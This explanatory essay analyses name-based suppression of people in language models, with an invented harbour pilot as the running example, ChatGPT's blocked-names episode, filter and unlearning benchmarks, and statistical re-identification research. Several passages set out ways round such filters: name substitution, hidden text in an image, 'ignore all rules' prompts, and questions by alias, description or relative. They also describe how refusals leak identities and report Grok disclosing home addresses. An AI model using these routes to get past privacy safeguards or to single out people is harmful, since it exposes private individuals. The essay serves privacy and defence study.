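# Why Blocking a Person's Name Does Not Hide the Person: Indirect Reference and Inference in Language Models

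## What it means to suppress a person by name

Suppressing a person by name is a way to keep a language model from giving out information about them. The developer picks a label for the person, nearly always the full name, and makes the system refuse, cut or fail to recall any information linked to that label. The suppression system identifies the person only by this label, called the entity key.

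A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT produce an answer by repeating that step. The predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Much of that text comes from the web and some of it concerns people, so a trained model can reproduce some of the information about them that appeared in newspapers, forums and staff lists. The weights contain no separate entry for each person, so a developer who wants to protect someone cannot look up a record and delete it, but can search for the person's name in text.

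### Why a developer would do it

Some people want a model to stop producing falsehoods about them. The privacy organisation noyb, in *AI hallucinations* (2025), described the case of a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. It produced a story in which he had murdered two of his children. The story gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The organisation complained to the Norwegian regulator, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the case, according to Meyerdierks and Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026). In the United States, a Delaware judge ruled in July 2026 that the activist Robby Starbuck could pursue a defamation suit against Google over the output of its former chatbot Bard, Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation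 Suit* (2026). A developer facing such a complaint cannot open the model's weights and correct the false sentence. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth for a public figure, OpenAI replied, by noyb's account, that it could not correct the data and could only "block" it on certain prompts.

Other requests concern information that may well be true. Under European data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how to apply, with or without an account. The person has to argue that the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. The form has fields for the details that appear in answers (a name, an email address, a phone number), links to the relevant chats and proof of identity. The company then weighs the person's privacy against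 free expression and the public interest. It does not explain there how it keeps the details out of later answers, and it warns that external websites and search engines will still carry them.

Search engines were already suppressing people by name. Since a 2014 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, people in Europe have been able to get links removed from the results for their name. Staufer (2025) reports in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that Google received an average of 47,000 such requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals, and that the search query behind each disputed link must contain the requester's name. The page stays online, and a search for other words can still lead to it. This is arguably a sensible compromise for a search engine, since most people who look someone up type the name.

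Physical safety is another reason to suppress a name. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism gave Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct current home addresses for at least ten of them. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) connects the result to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records. Abusive people have used these companies' listings for decades to find and attack their victims. Some of the prompts contained only a name and the word "address". A block on the name would have stopped Grok from answering those, but only for people who had requested one in advance.

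### Where the key acts

A key can act on the prompt, on the answer, or through the weights.

A name filter on the prompt checks the user's text against a list of protected names before the model receives it, and refuses on a match. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call this an input filter. A filter can also compare texts by meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can measure how close two texts are. Staufer, for instance, counted two answers as equal if the similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.75, where identical texts score 1, and so accepted "British English" for "English" as somebody's native language. A near-duplicate filter applies the same method to whole prompts and blocks any that are close enough to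 a stored one.

A filter on the answer checks the model's draft before the user sees it. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on suppression during generation, lists the usual tools as keyword matching, a simple classifier, or a large model that reads the draft. Of these, only keyword matching relies on the name alone. ChatGPT appears to have had something like it in late 2024, when it broke off answers containing certain names. Filters don't change the model's weights. Bogen and colleagues point out that they may also require the operator to keep the information it wants to hide, because the filter needs something to compare the text with.

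Changing a model's weights to suppress a person's name is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model, or its behaviour, so that it acts as if it had never learned certain material. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that researchers call unlearning. Removal means taking the material out of the training data and, in its simplest form, training a new model from scratch. Suppression means making unwanted output less likely, with no guarantee that the model could never produce it. Retraining a large model for one person's request is prohibitively expensive, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, presents suppression as a practical substitute that can act on the input, the model's internal state or its output.

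The name enters unlearning through the forget set, the examples that tell the method what to remove. Staufer treats an item of personal data as a link between a subject, a property and a value (a person, "occupation", "biologist") and tests for it with sentences that supply the subject's name and measure how likely the model rates the true value. A forget set built on the same pattern would cover each link as reached from the name. Even when the name is given, the results depend heavily on wording. On a strict count that required consistency across phrasings, Meta's model LLaMA 3.1-8B ranked the true value above 100 false ones at a rate of 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. When one successful phrasing was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. A developer who tests a suppressed name with only one or two sentences may easily miss a fact that another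 wording would bring up.

The requester usually doesn't know which training texts are responsible, either. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied this problem for songs and books. A rights holder can name the work but cannot identify all the quotations and near-copies that help the model recall it. When they gathered forget sets by text retrieval, the suppression was not selective. A method that took the later evaluation into account nearly eliminated the requested passages, but it also removed a substantial amount of text that nobody had asked to remove. A person's traces are presumably more scattered than a song's. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a hypothetical case of what can follow, in which a company processes a batch of deletion requests together and publishes the final weights. The model still repeats the personal data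 of one requester, Bob, who has no further chance to object.

### Five questions about a harbour pilot

Nora Tennick, an invented person, is the only harbour pilot in the invented town of Garrowport, where she boards incoming ships and guides them to the quay. She writes a column about tides in the local paper under the name Nell Garrow. Her son, Tomas Wray, runs a shop for ships' supplies. She has Crohn's disease, a chronic illness of the gut, and has told few people. Years ago an acquaintance mentioned her illness on a web forum, and the post ended up in a model's training data. She has asked the developer to keep the illness out of the model's answers, and the developer enters "Nora Tennick" as the entity key.

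| Question | Key in the question? | Key in a short answer? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What illness does Nora Tennick have? | Yes | Not necessarily | Name-to-fact |
| What illness does Nell Garrow have? | No | No | Name-to-fact, by alias |
| Who is the harbour pilot in Garrowport? | No | Yes | Description-to-name |
| What illness does the harbour pilot in Garrowport have? | No | No | Name-free |
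| What illness does Tomas Wray's mother have? | No | No | Name-free, through a relative |

A name-to-fact question gives the name and asks for a fact. A description-to-name question describes a person and asks who it is. A name-free question describes a person and asks for a fact, so the person's name appears in neither the question nor the answer. The question about Wray's mother counts as name-free because it contains his name but not hers. The alias question has the form of a name-to-fact question, but the name it uses is not on the list. Adding "Nell Garrow" to the list would fix that if the developer knew about the column.

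No such repair exists for name-free questions. Let *k* be the key, *x* the question and *y* the answer. By definition, an exact-name check fires only if *k* occurs in *x* or *y*, and in a name-free exchange it occurs in neither. Listing every name she has ever used does not help, because the same reasoning holds for each. The developer could list descriptions too, but many descriptions fit the same person, and a few ordinary facts together are often enough to identify someone. If the model happens to answer the fourth question with a full sentence that includes her name, the output check fires, so her privacy depends on how the model words its answer.

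The argument applies only to exact checks on the two texts. A second model that reads the draft for its meaning might catch the disclosure, and so might a rule about kinds of information. OpenAI, for example, says that it trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as addresses, and a rule like that needs no key. Unlearning differs from both because it alters the model that would have to produce the answer. Only experiments can settle whether a model that has unlearned "Nora Tennick has Crohn's disease" can still answer the question about the harbour pilot.

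### Who she is and what is true of her

Statisticians faced this problem long before chatbots, when they published survey records with the names deleted. They distinguish two kinds of disclosure. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, a United Nations office that advises aid organisations, calls it identity disclosure when someone can associate a known individual with a released record, and attribute disclosure when someone can determine a new characteristic of an individual from the released data. Of the five questions about Tennick, only the one asking who the pilot is concerns identity, and the other four concern attributes.

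Attribute disclosure can happen without identity disclosure. The glossary in Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* defines attribute disclosure as attribution independent of identification, and gives empty cells in published tables as the typical source. Suppose the Garrowport harbour office published a table of staff illnesses by job, and the row for pilots was empty except under Crohn's disease. Any reader who knows that the town has a pilot would learn the pilot's illness without finding her record or name.

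A weaker form, inferential disclosure, occurs when released data let someone estimate a characteristic more accurately than they otherwise could. *Measuring Risk*, part of an online guide to disclosure control, gives the example of a statistical model that predicts a respondent's income from other recorded attributes. Statisticians generally do not try to prevent this form, because researchers need the data to draw inferences. It is harder to disregard with language models. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's data. A user then supplies some public details about that person, the model combines them with what it learned from similar people, and the output reveals the person's health status. This could happen even if every trace of the name were gone from the training data.

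A key tests whether a string is present. Privacy depends on what a questioner can learn by combining the answer with auxiliary information, meaning whatever the questioner already knows or can look up elsewhere. A neighbour who knows that Tennick is the pilot might have put the chance that she has Crohn's disease at one in several hundred. After a truthful answer to the question about the harbour pilot, the neighbour is nearly certain, yet the string test returns "absent" throughout. The test can also wrongly block a question about pilotage fees that happens to mention her, or one about a different Nora Tennick. In the Norwegian case, a name filter on the answer could have deleted the man's name from the false story but left his home town and the number and sex of his children, and people who know him would quite possibly have recognised him from those details. European data protection law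 protects anyone who is identifiable, whether or not they are named.

### Who is asking

How much this gap matters depends on who is asking. Skinner, in *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data*, assumes an intruder who has the published output and wants to learn something about a respondent. For a chatbot, it helps to be more specific about what the intruder knows and how hard they try.

A casual user, such as an employer checking an applicant, has a name and asks a question or two. Suppression by name works well in this case, which is also where a false murder story does much of its damage. A persistent user continues after the refusal, rewording the question and asking smaller ones whose answers each reveal little but reveal more when combined.

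Someone who already knows the target needs far less persistence. A colleague or a former partner already knows about the job, the pen name and the son, so they can skip the description-to-name question and ask only for the missing attribute. Such questioners are probably the most worrying for Tennick, because nearly everyone in Garrowport knows that Tennick brings the ships in.

The remaining questioner is a search-enabled agent, a language model that can search the web and read the results before it answers. It can start with as little information as the casual user and find what the colleague knew by searching. ChatGPT already searches the web when users ask who somebody is, and noyb credits that change with ending the murder story about the Norwegian man, although the false data may remain in the model. Search helped him because the accusation was false, but Tennick's illness is real and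 the forum post may still be online, so a search could reveal the illness even after the developer had removed that information from the weights.

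## Filters that match names or similar prompts

Developers filter prompts and answers in four main ways: by matching strings, querying a second language model, running a trained classifier, and measuring the distance between embeddings.

### How the four checks work

String matching compares the text with a list of names, character by character. If "Nora Tennick" is on the list, the software blocks any prompt or answer that contains those twelve characters in that order. It misses "Nora J. Tennick" unless somebody has added that version to the list. The developer can set the filter to ignore capitalization or to match the surname alone. Matching the surname catches more mentions of her but also blocks mentions of anyone else named Tennick.

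A second language model can make the same decision more flexibly. The developer sends it the text and the list, and asks whether the text concerns anyone on the list. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried this on draft answers in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, using a one-line yes-or-no question. A model used this way can catch a misspelling or "Ms Tennick". It could also catch "the harbour pilot in Garrowport", but only if it can link that job to her, so the filter would depend on a model that has learned the connection the developer wants to hide.

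A trained classifier works from examples instead of a list. The developer runs questions through a language model whose weights stay fixed, then trains one small layer on the numbers the model computes for each question, to separate the questions to block from the questions to allow. The layer learns whatever distinguishes the two sets, so if every question in the "block" set contains a protected name, it may learn little besides the names.

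An embedding check compares a new prompt with what the developer has stored about earlier deletion requests. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, describe a version that doesn't keep the requests themselves. Their software sorts the questions in a request into clusters of similar meaning. For each cluster it computes a centroid, which is the average of the embeddings, and a language model writes a one-sentence rule saying what the questions have in common. The developer can then throw the questions away. When a prompt *x* arrives, the software computes its embedding *e* and its average distance from the *k* nearest centroids (*k* is a plain number here, not the entity key):

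$$d_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{c \in N_k(e)} \left(1 - \langle e, c \rangle\right)$$

*N<sub>k</sub>(e)* is the set of those *k* centroids, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the average distance exceeds a threshold τ, the prompt goes straight to the model. Otherwise a language model checks the prompt against the rules of the three nearest clusters, and the system refuses only if this check finds a match.

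The table gives an example of this for Tennick, using only invented figures. It uses τ = 0.30 and two stored clusters, one about her health and one about her work.

| Prompt | Distance to nearest centroid | Distance to second centroid | Average | With *k* = 2 | With *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What illness does Nora Tennick have? | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 | Rule check | Rule check |
| What illness does the harbour pilot in Garrowport have? | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.34 | Passes | Rule check |
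| How do I change a bicycle tyre? | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | Passes | Passes |

The formula does not depend on names, so an embedding check can in principle stop a question that contains no name. Whether it does depends on where the embedding model places the question and on how the developer sets *k* and τ. Pan and Wang used *k* = 1 in their main runs. With *k* = 5, the system refused 93.3% of hazardous biology questions, down from 96.8%. They set τ so that at least 95% of the questions in every request fall inside it, so up to 5% of the requester's own examples may pass unchecked. The rule check has the same difficulty as the second language model. If the rule mentions only Nora Tennick, the model that applies it must identify her as the pilot to answer "yes".

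### The names ChatGPT would not write

The best-known name filter in a commercial chatbot probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. In early 2023, ChatGPT said he had been found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, an entity of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). He threatened to sue. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. A few months later, the site's reporters noticed that ChatGPT stopped working when his name came up.

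Few others noticed until late November 2024, when users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it reached the name "David Mayer". Within days they found five more names that had the same effect: Hood, the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the Italian data protection regulator Guido Scorza, and David Faber, which is the name of a television news anchor.

OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and by 3 December the name worked again. OpenAI gave Zittrain more detail for an essay reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). It told him that ChatGPT treats a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or to avoid persistent hallucinations. The mechanism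 was a patch from early 2023, and the company planned to build something more refined. Zittrain had never complained, but around 2023 the company spot-checked the names of a few professors and added his to the list because of fabrications that turned up about him.

The reasons for the other blocks can only be inferred. Turley wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist, but according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, he said OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had posted advice on using European data protection law to get one's data deleted from ChatGPT, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI blocked his name to grant his own deletion request. Nobody could explain why Faber's name was blocked. A legal threat alone doesn't seem to have been enough, since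 Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI, was not on the list.

OpenAI would not say which David Mayer its tool had flagged, either. Many people suspected it was the film producer David Mayer de Rothschild. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) argued that this was unlikely because ChatGPT readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild". This is weak evidence, because a filter that looks for the string "David Mayer" would let "David de Rothschild" through no matter whom it was meant to protect. Rothschild's statement that he had made no such request is stronger evidence.

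The campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported in April 2025 that Turley's name was still blocked. It is unclear whether any of the blocks remain in 2026.

ChatGPT's behavior suggests that the filter matched strings in its answers. ChatGPT stopped, sometimes halfway through a word, when the answer to a question was Zittrain's name, even if the question had not mentioned him. It ran normally when the answer included his middle initial, or when a user had told it to replace the name with another word. A user who requested a replacement presumably got the same information about him with one word changed. Ars Technica found that developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface encountered no block, so the filter was in the ChatGPT product and the model itself could still write every name on the list.

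### One string, several people

Hundreds or thousands of people are probably called David Mayer. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) describes David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester whose travel plans and bank transfers kept failing because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the same name as an alias. The professor died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether the block had anything to do with him, but the block and the watch list make the same error of treating a name as if it identified only one person.

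While the block was in force, a user reported asking ChatGPT about the rebel under his real name, and it answered at length. When the user then asked about the rebel's aliases, the answer stopped with an error, apparently at "David Mayer". If OpenAI wanted to suppress information about the rebel, the filter failed, since it blocked only one of his aliases. The filter also had a flaw if the aim was to protect the professor, because it interrupted an answer about someone else.

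If a fixed string halts the system, people can also use that string to halt it deliberately. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering inside a picture of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who had not noticed the lettering would not have known why. A website owner could perhaps have kept ChatGPT from summarising a page by putting a blocked name in it.

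The filter also harmed the people on its list. When Zittrain asked ChatGPT who had founded the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, it named two of his colleagues and left him out, though he is also a founder. A filter that cannot tell a false accusation from a list of founders has to remove both. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complained that a person whom the system has defamed then disappears from it, with little recourse.

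### How a block can confirm an identity

ChatGPT's error message appeared for names on the list but not others, so anyone could check whether a name was listed by typing it. Users working together found six listed names this way. Being on the list itself suggested a complaint, a legal threat or a privacy request, and strangers began to guess which. Reddit's conspiracy forum had five threads about Mayer when 404 Media looked. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* mentions the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

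The leak is more serious when the question mentions the private information. Suppose someone asks which of the twelve people who work at Garrowport harbour has Crohn's disease, and the filter cuts the answer off. The questioner now knows that the answer contained a blocked name. If Nora Tennick's is the only one of the twelve names that produces the same error when typed alone, the questioner can conclude that she has Crohn's, although the chatbot never printed her name.

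This inference can be wrong, because the filter reacts to what the model was about to write, and the model may have been making it up. But a block probably makes the claim more believable than a printed answer would. Readers know that chatbots invent things about people, while a block looks as if somebody has decided that the information is true and should stay hidden.

Operators of statistical databases have long known that a refusal can reveal information. A developer can reduce this leak by making the model reply to questions about a listed name exactly as it would for any other private person. The model must then either decline questions about many people who never asked for protection or behave as though it had never heard of the listed people. Unlearning methods are designed to achieve the second option, and researchers usually test them on fictitious people.

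### Tests on invented authors

TOFU is a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to suppress what it learned about two, ten or twenty of the authors while keeping the rest. Because the authors appear in no other text, any information a model has about them must come from this training.

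Thaker and colleagues used TOFU in 2024 to test whether simple filters could match methods that change the weights. With two, ten and twenty authors on the list, matching names in the draft answer blocked 100%, 94% and 92% of the questions about them, and the model still answered every permitted question correctly. GPT-4, asked whether the draft concerned a listed author, blocked between 92% and 98% of the questions about listed authors and hardly ever blocked a permitted answer. With ten authors listed, the much smaller LLaMA-2-7B blocked 99.5% of the questions it should have, but only 9.9% of the permitted questions still got a correct answer. Newer models surpassed both GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-7B long ago.

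The score for name matching reflects the benchmark more than the filter. Thaker and colleagues explain that nearly every question in TOFU names the one author it concerns, and that most of the paraphrased answers in its evaluation set do too. TOFU therefore consists almost entirely of name-to-fact questions, which correspond to only one of the five questions about Tennick. Thaker and colleagues thought keyword matching unlikely to work in general and asked for benchmarks in which telling the two groups apart is not trivial.

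Pan and Wang used the same benchmark to test the effect of changing the wording. They trained a classifier of the kind described above and compared it with ICCU on paraphrased questions and on machine translations into six languages. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three sets of authors, for four of those languages.

| Wording of the question | Blocked by the classifier | Blocked by ICCU | Permitted questions that ICCU wrongly refused |
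|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 100% | 92.5–97.5% | 0.6–7.5% |
| Paraphrased English | 92.0–95.0% | 94.0–95.0% | 1.4–9.7% |
| French | 49.2–80.0% | 93.8–97.5% | 1.8–9.0% |
| Portuguese | 11.5–32.5% | 92.5–95.0% | 1.0–8.2% |
| Russian | 11.3–20.0% | 94.5–100% | 4.9–12.2% |
| Chinese | 6.7–10.0% | 90.7–97.5% | 27.7–32.3% |

The classifier caught every question in its original form but failed when the questions were translated. Pan and Wang attribute ICCU's consistency across languages to its multilingual embedding model, which places a question and its translation close together. The exception was Chinese, where ICCU still caught most questions about suppressed authors but also refused about three in ten permitted questions, because the embeddings of the two groups overlapped.

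The Portuguese figures are odd because translation would normally leave an author's name unchanged. A classifier trained on English questions evidently learns something about English questions as well as about the names in them. A plain string match would quite possibly have caught far more than the classifier did, but Pan and Wang did not include one in the comparison.

The paraphrase test in *ICCU* probably does not show whether suppression works when a question omits the name. According to the paper's appendix, the suppressed questions in this test came from TOFU's official set of paraphrases, but the appendix does not specify whether they keep the authors' names. They probably do, since a paraphrase of "When was this author born?" has to identify the author somehow, and the one sample question printed in the appendix gives the full name. The tests with manipulative prompts have the same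 limit. ICCU refused 94% to 100% of the suppressed questions when the researchers added instructions to ignore all rules, but the original question, including the name, remained intact.

These experiments show that a good filter can recognise a question about a named person when it is reworded, translated or preceded by distracting text. They do not show whether a filter can recognise a question that refers to the person by a description or pen name, or through a relative. Unlearning researchers have begun to test such questions, but these experiments did not test the classifier or ICCU on them.

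*GUARD* begins the same way, with a small classifier that decides whether the prompt concerns suppressed material. If it does, the software finds the most similar stored answer, picks out the phrases that state the fact, and penalises them as the model writes, so that the model has to continue with something else. For Tennick, the penalised phrase would be "Crohn's disease" rather than her name, and the user would see an ordinary sentence instead of an error.

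TOFU includes a statistical test of how closely a system resembles a model never trained on the suppressed authors, with 1 as the best score. On the set of two authors, with a Llama 2 model, *GUARD* scored 0.165 and an ordinary output filter scored 0.0002. The output filter leaked nothing, but it scored lower because a flat refusal does not look like ignorance. *GUARD* disguises the block better, which matters for the problem of confirmed identities, but its protection still depends on classifying the prompt correctly. If the classifier misses the question about the harbour pilot, the software never looks up the phrases to forbid. The developer also has to keep the stored answers, including Tennick's illness.

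### What the filters do well

Few methods work better than a filter when a user casually asks for a fact about a named person. Adding one line to the filter's list would have stopped the false story about the Norwegian man the same day. Thaker and colleagues assumed roughly this kind of user, who asks ordinary questions and doesn't try to trick the system or adapt to its answers.

Filters are also fast and easy to change. In Pan and Wang's tests on TOFU, the embedding check dealt with most permitted questions quickly, so permitted questions took between 2 and 7 milliseconds on average, while questions about suppressed authors took about 85. After twenty successive suppression requests, covering a hundred authors, the refusal rate for each earlier request had changed by at most two percentage points. A developer can undo a request by deleting its rules. OpenAI unblocked David Mayer's name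 about a week after the first posts about it, whereas a method that had changed the weights might have required another round of training.

A harder problem is that longer lists of names catch more people who share them. OpenAI's list had only a handful of known entries, yet one was a name that many people share. A list that grew as fast as Google's removal requests would soon include many of the most common names in Europe. Techdirt judged that hard-coded blocks may be the least costly answer to legal threats but are neither sustainable nor scalable. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to make shared names unique. To tell one David Mayer from the others, a developer would have to store more about him, such as his year of birth, town or profession.

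## Why a few ordinary facts single out one person

A year of birth, a town and a profession can distinguish one David Mayer from another because each fact rules out most of the people who share the name. The same facts rule out people just as well without a name. Identifying a person from a description means, in effect, starting with the whole population and keeping only the people who match every detail.

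Statisticians call a full name or an identity number a direct identifier, because it identifies one person by itself. A quasi-identifier is an ordinary fact, such as a birth date or a job, that singles a person out when combined with other facts.

### Counting in bits

This narrowing is usually measured in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so picking one person from *n* equally likely candidates takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, or about 28 bits for the population of the United States and 33 for the world.

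A fact that fits a share *p* of the candidates supplies −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A person's sex supplies about 1 bit, and a birthday without the year supplies about 8.5, since it fits one person in 365. Rarer facts supply more. If one person in 100,000 were a harbour pilot, Nora Tennick's job would supply 16.6 bits, about half the number needed to single her out from everyone on Earth.

The bits can be added together only if the facts are independent. "Garrowport" adds a lot of information to "harbour pilot", but "works near the sea" adds none. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* treats the facts as independent and gets 29.7 bits for an American's ZIP code (a five-digit postcode), sex and full date of birth. That would be enough to identify everyone in the country if people were spread evenly over the possible combinations, but they aren't, so some people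 share all three facts with someone else.

### Birth date, postcode and sex

In the 1990s many American states collected hospital records that left out patients' names but kept their ZIP codes, birth dates and sex. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes paying twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts next to each voter's name and address. Matching a nameless record with a named one is called linkage. It is one form of re-identification, which means finding out who a nameless record or text belongs to.

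Linkage gives a reliable name only if the three facts fit one person. A rough calculation with Sweeney's figures shows how often to expect that. Take 365 birthdays, 76 years of birth and two sexes, which gives 365 × 76 × 2 = 55,480 combinations, or cells, within each ZIP code. With 29,343 ZIP codes there are about 1.63 billion cells for the 248 million people in the 1990 census, or 0.15 people per cell. Suppose that everyone lands in a cell at random. A person is unique if all the other *n* − 1 people land in other cells, and with *N* cells the probability of that is

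$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{n-1} \approx e^{-n/N} = e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$$

So about 86% of people would be unique. The other 14% would share a cell, even though there are more than six cells per person, because a random spread leaves most cells empty and puts two or three people in some of the others.

Real populations are less evenly spread than this. The average ZIP code had about 8,500 residents, but one in Massachusetts had 65,001, and for a ZIP code of that size the formula gives only 31%. Ages cluster as well. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, calculates that in a ZIP code near Harvard with about a thousand 20-year-old men, only about 6% of them had a unique birth date. Old people and residents of small towns are much easier to single out.

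Sweeney tried to allow for this by dividing the residents of each ZIP code into eight age bands. She counted everyone in a band as likely to be unique if the band had no more people than there were possible combinations of birth date and sex, and counted nobody otherwise. By this rule, 87% of Americans were likely to be unique. The figure fell to 53% when she replaced the ZIP code with the town, and to 18% with the county.

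The rule overstates uniqueness in most groups. The band from 19 to 24 has 4,380 combinations, so in a ZIP code with 4,000 people of that age, Sweeney would have counted all 4,000 as unique. The formula above gives 40%, or about 1,600. The rule understates uniqueness in groups above the limit. Some people in a group of 5,000 would be unique, but Sweeney counted none. Most Americans, however, lived in groups below the limit.

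Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census, which lists the residents of each ZIP code area by sex and single year of age. Golle assumed only that births fall evenly across the year. The table gives the share of the population that was unique if the questioner also knew each person's sex.

| What the questioner knows of the birth date | With the ZIP code | With the county |
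|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

For 1990, Golle's figure with the full birth date and ZIP code was 61%, compared with Sweeney's 87%. Golle didn't know enough about Sweeney's method to explain the gap, but suspected that it came from the coarser age data available for ZIP codes in 1990. Sweeney's counting rule seems at least as likely a reason.

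The lower figure is still a majority, and people who aren't unique may share their details with only a few others. With the county and the full birth date, 43.6% of people were in a group of five or fewer, counting themselves. The table also shows that uniqueness depends heavily on the precision of the birth date, since almost nobody is unique without the day and month. The typical person under 50 shared sex, ZIP code and year of birth with about 200 others.

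### Film ratings and phone locations

A list of risky facts would obviously include postcodes and birth dates, but other records identify people through facts that nobody would think to list.

In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Picking one record out of that many takes 19 bits. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much a questioner would have to know about a subscriber's viewing to find the right record. Their program gives each record *r* a score:

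$$\text{Score}(r) = \sum_i \frac{1}{\log n_i}\, s_i(r)$$

The sum runs over the films the questioner knows about. *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of subscribers who rated film *i*, and *s<sub>i</sub>(r)* measures how closely the rating and date in the record match what the questioner believes. Dividing by the logarithm of *n<sub>i</sub>* gives films with fewer ratings more weight, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. Errors lower the score without ruling the record out. The program accepts the best record only if its score exceeds the second-best score by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

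To test this, Narayanan and Shmatikov drew films from a subscriber's own record, added errors and checked whether the program could find the record again. Eight films were enough for 99% of records, even with two of the eight completely wrong and the dates off by up to two weeks. Two films were enough for 68% of records when the dates were accurate to three days. Without any dates, the program still singled out 84% of records from six correct films out of eight, all outside the 500 most rated.

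These percentages measure how distinctive the records were, not how many subscribers a stranger could have named, because the questioner's knowledge in the test came from the dataset itself. For a more realistic trial, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb, where many people write under their real names. They found two strong matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up, while for nearly all the other users the lead was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two matches, though a coincidence of that size is very unlikely. From one of the matched records they could infer the user's political views, which his IMDb ratings did not reveal.

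A single film is a weak quasi-identifier because hundreds of other subscribers have usually rated it too. The combination of films identifies the subscriber, and each acquaintance may know about different films in it. A developer's list of descriptions of Tennick would be incomplete for the same reason.

Movements are just as distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd*, De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with the hour and nearest antenna for each record. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data coarser helped surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports a lower figure for the Chinese city of Shenzhen, where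 four points singled out about 75% of people and further points raised the share only to about 80%.

### Is it the right person?

The Netflix and phone figures count people who are unique in a dataset, which is a weaker condition than being unique in the population. A hospital's records may contain only one man with a certain birth date and postcode, while another man with the same details lives nearby and has never been a patient there. Someone who finds the second man on a voter list and matches his name to the record has identified the wrong person. To rule this out, they would need a complete list of the population, with names, and almost nobody has one. Barth-Jones calls the belief in such lists "the myth of the perfect population register".

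Barth-Jones's main example is the most famous re-identification, that of William Weld. Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996 and spent a night in hospital. The state's insurance commission had released hospital data on state employees without their names. Sweeney, then a graduate student, found Weld's record, reportedly by linking it to the Cambridge voter list, on which no one else had his combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code. But the list covered only 55% of the city's residents, so someone missing from it could have shared that combination. According to the 2000 census, 174 men aged 50 lived in that ZIP code. Barth-Jones puts the probability that none of the others shared Weld's birthday at (364/365)<sup>173</sup>, or 62%. On this account, news reports of his collapse, which gave the date, the hospital and the diagnosis, made the match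 certain.

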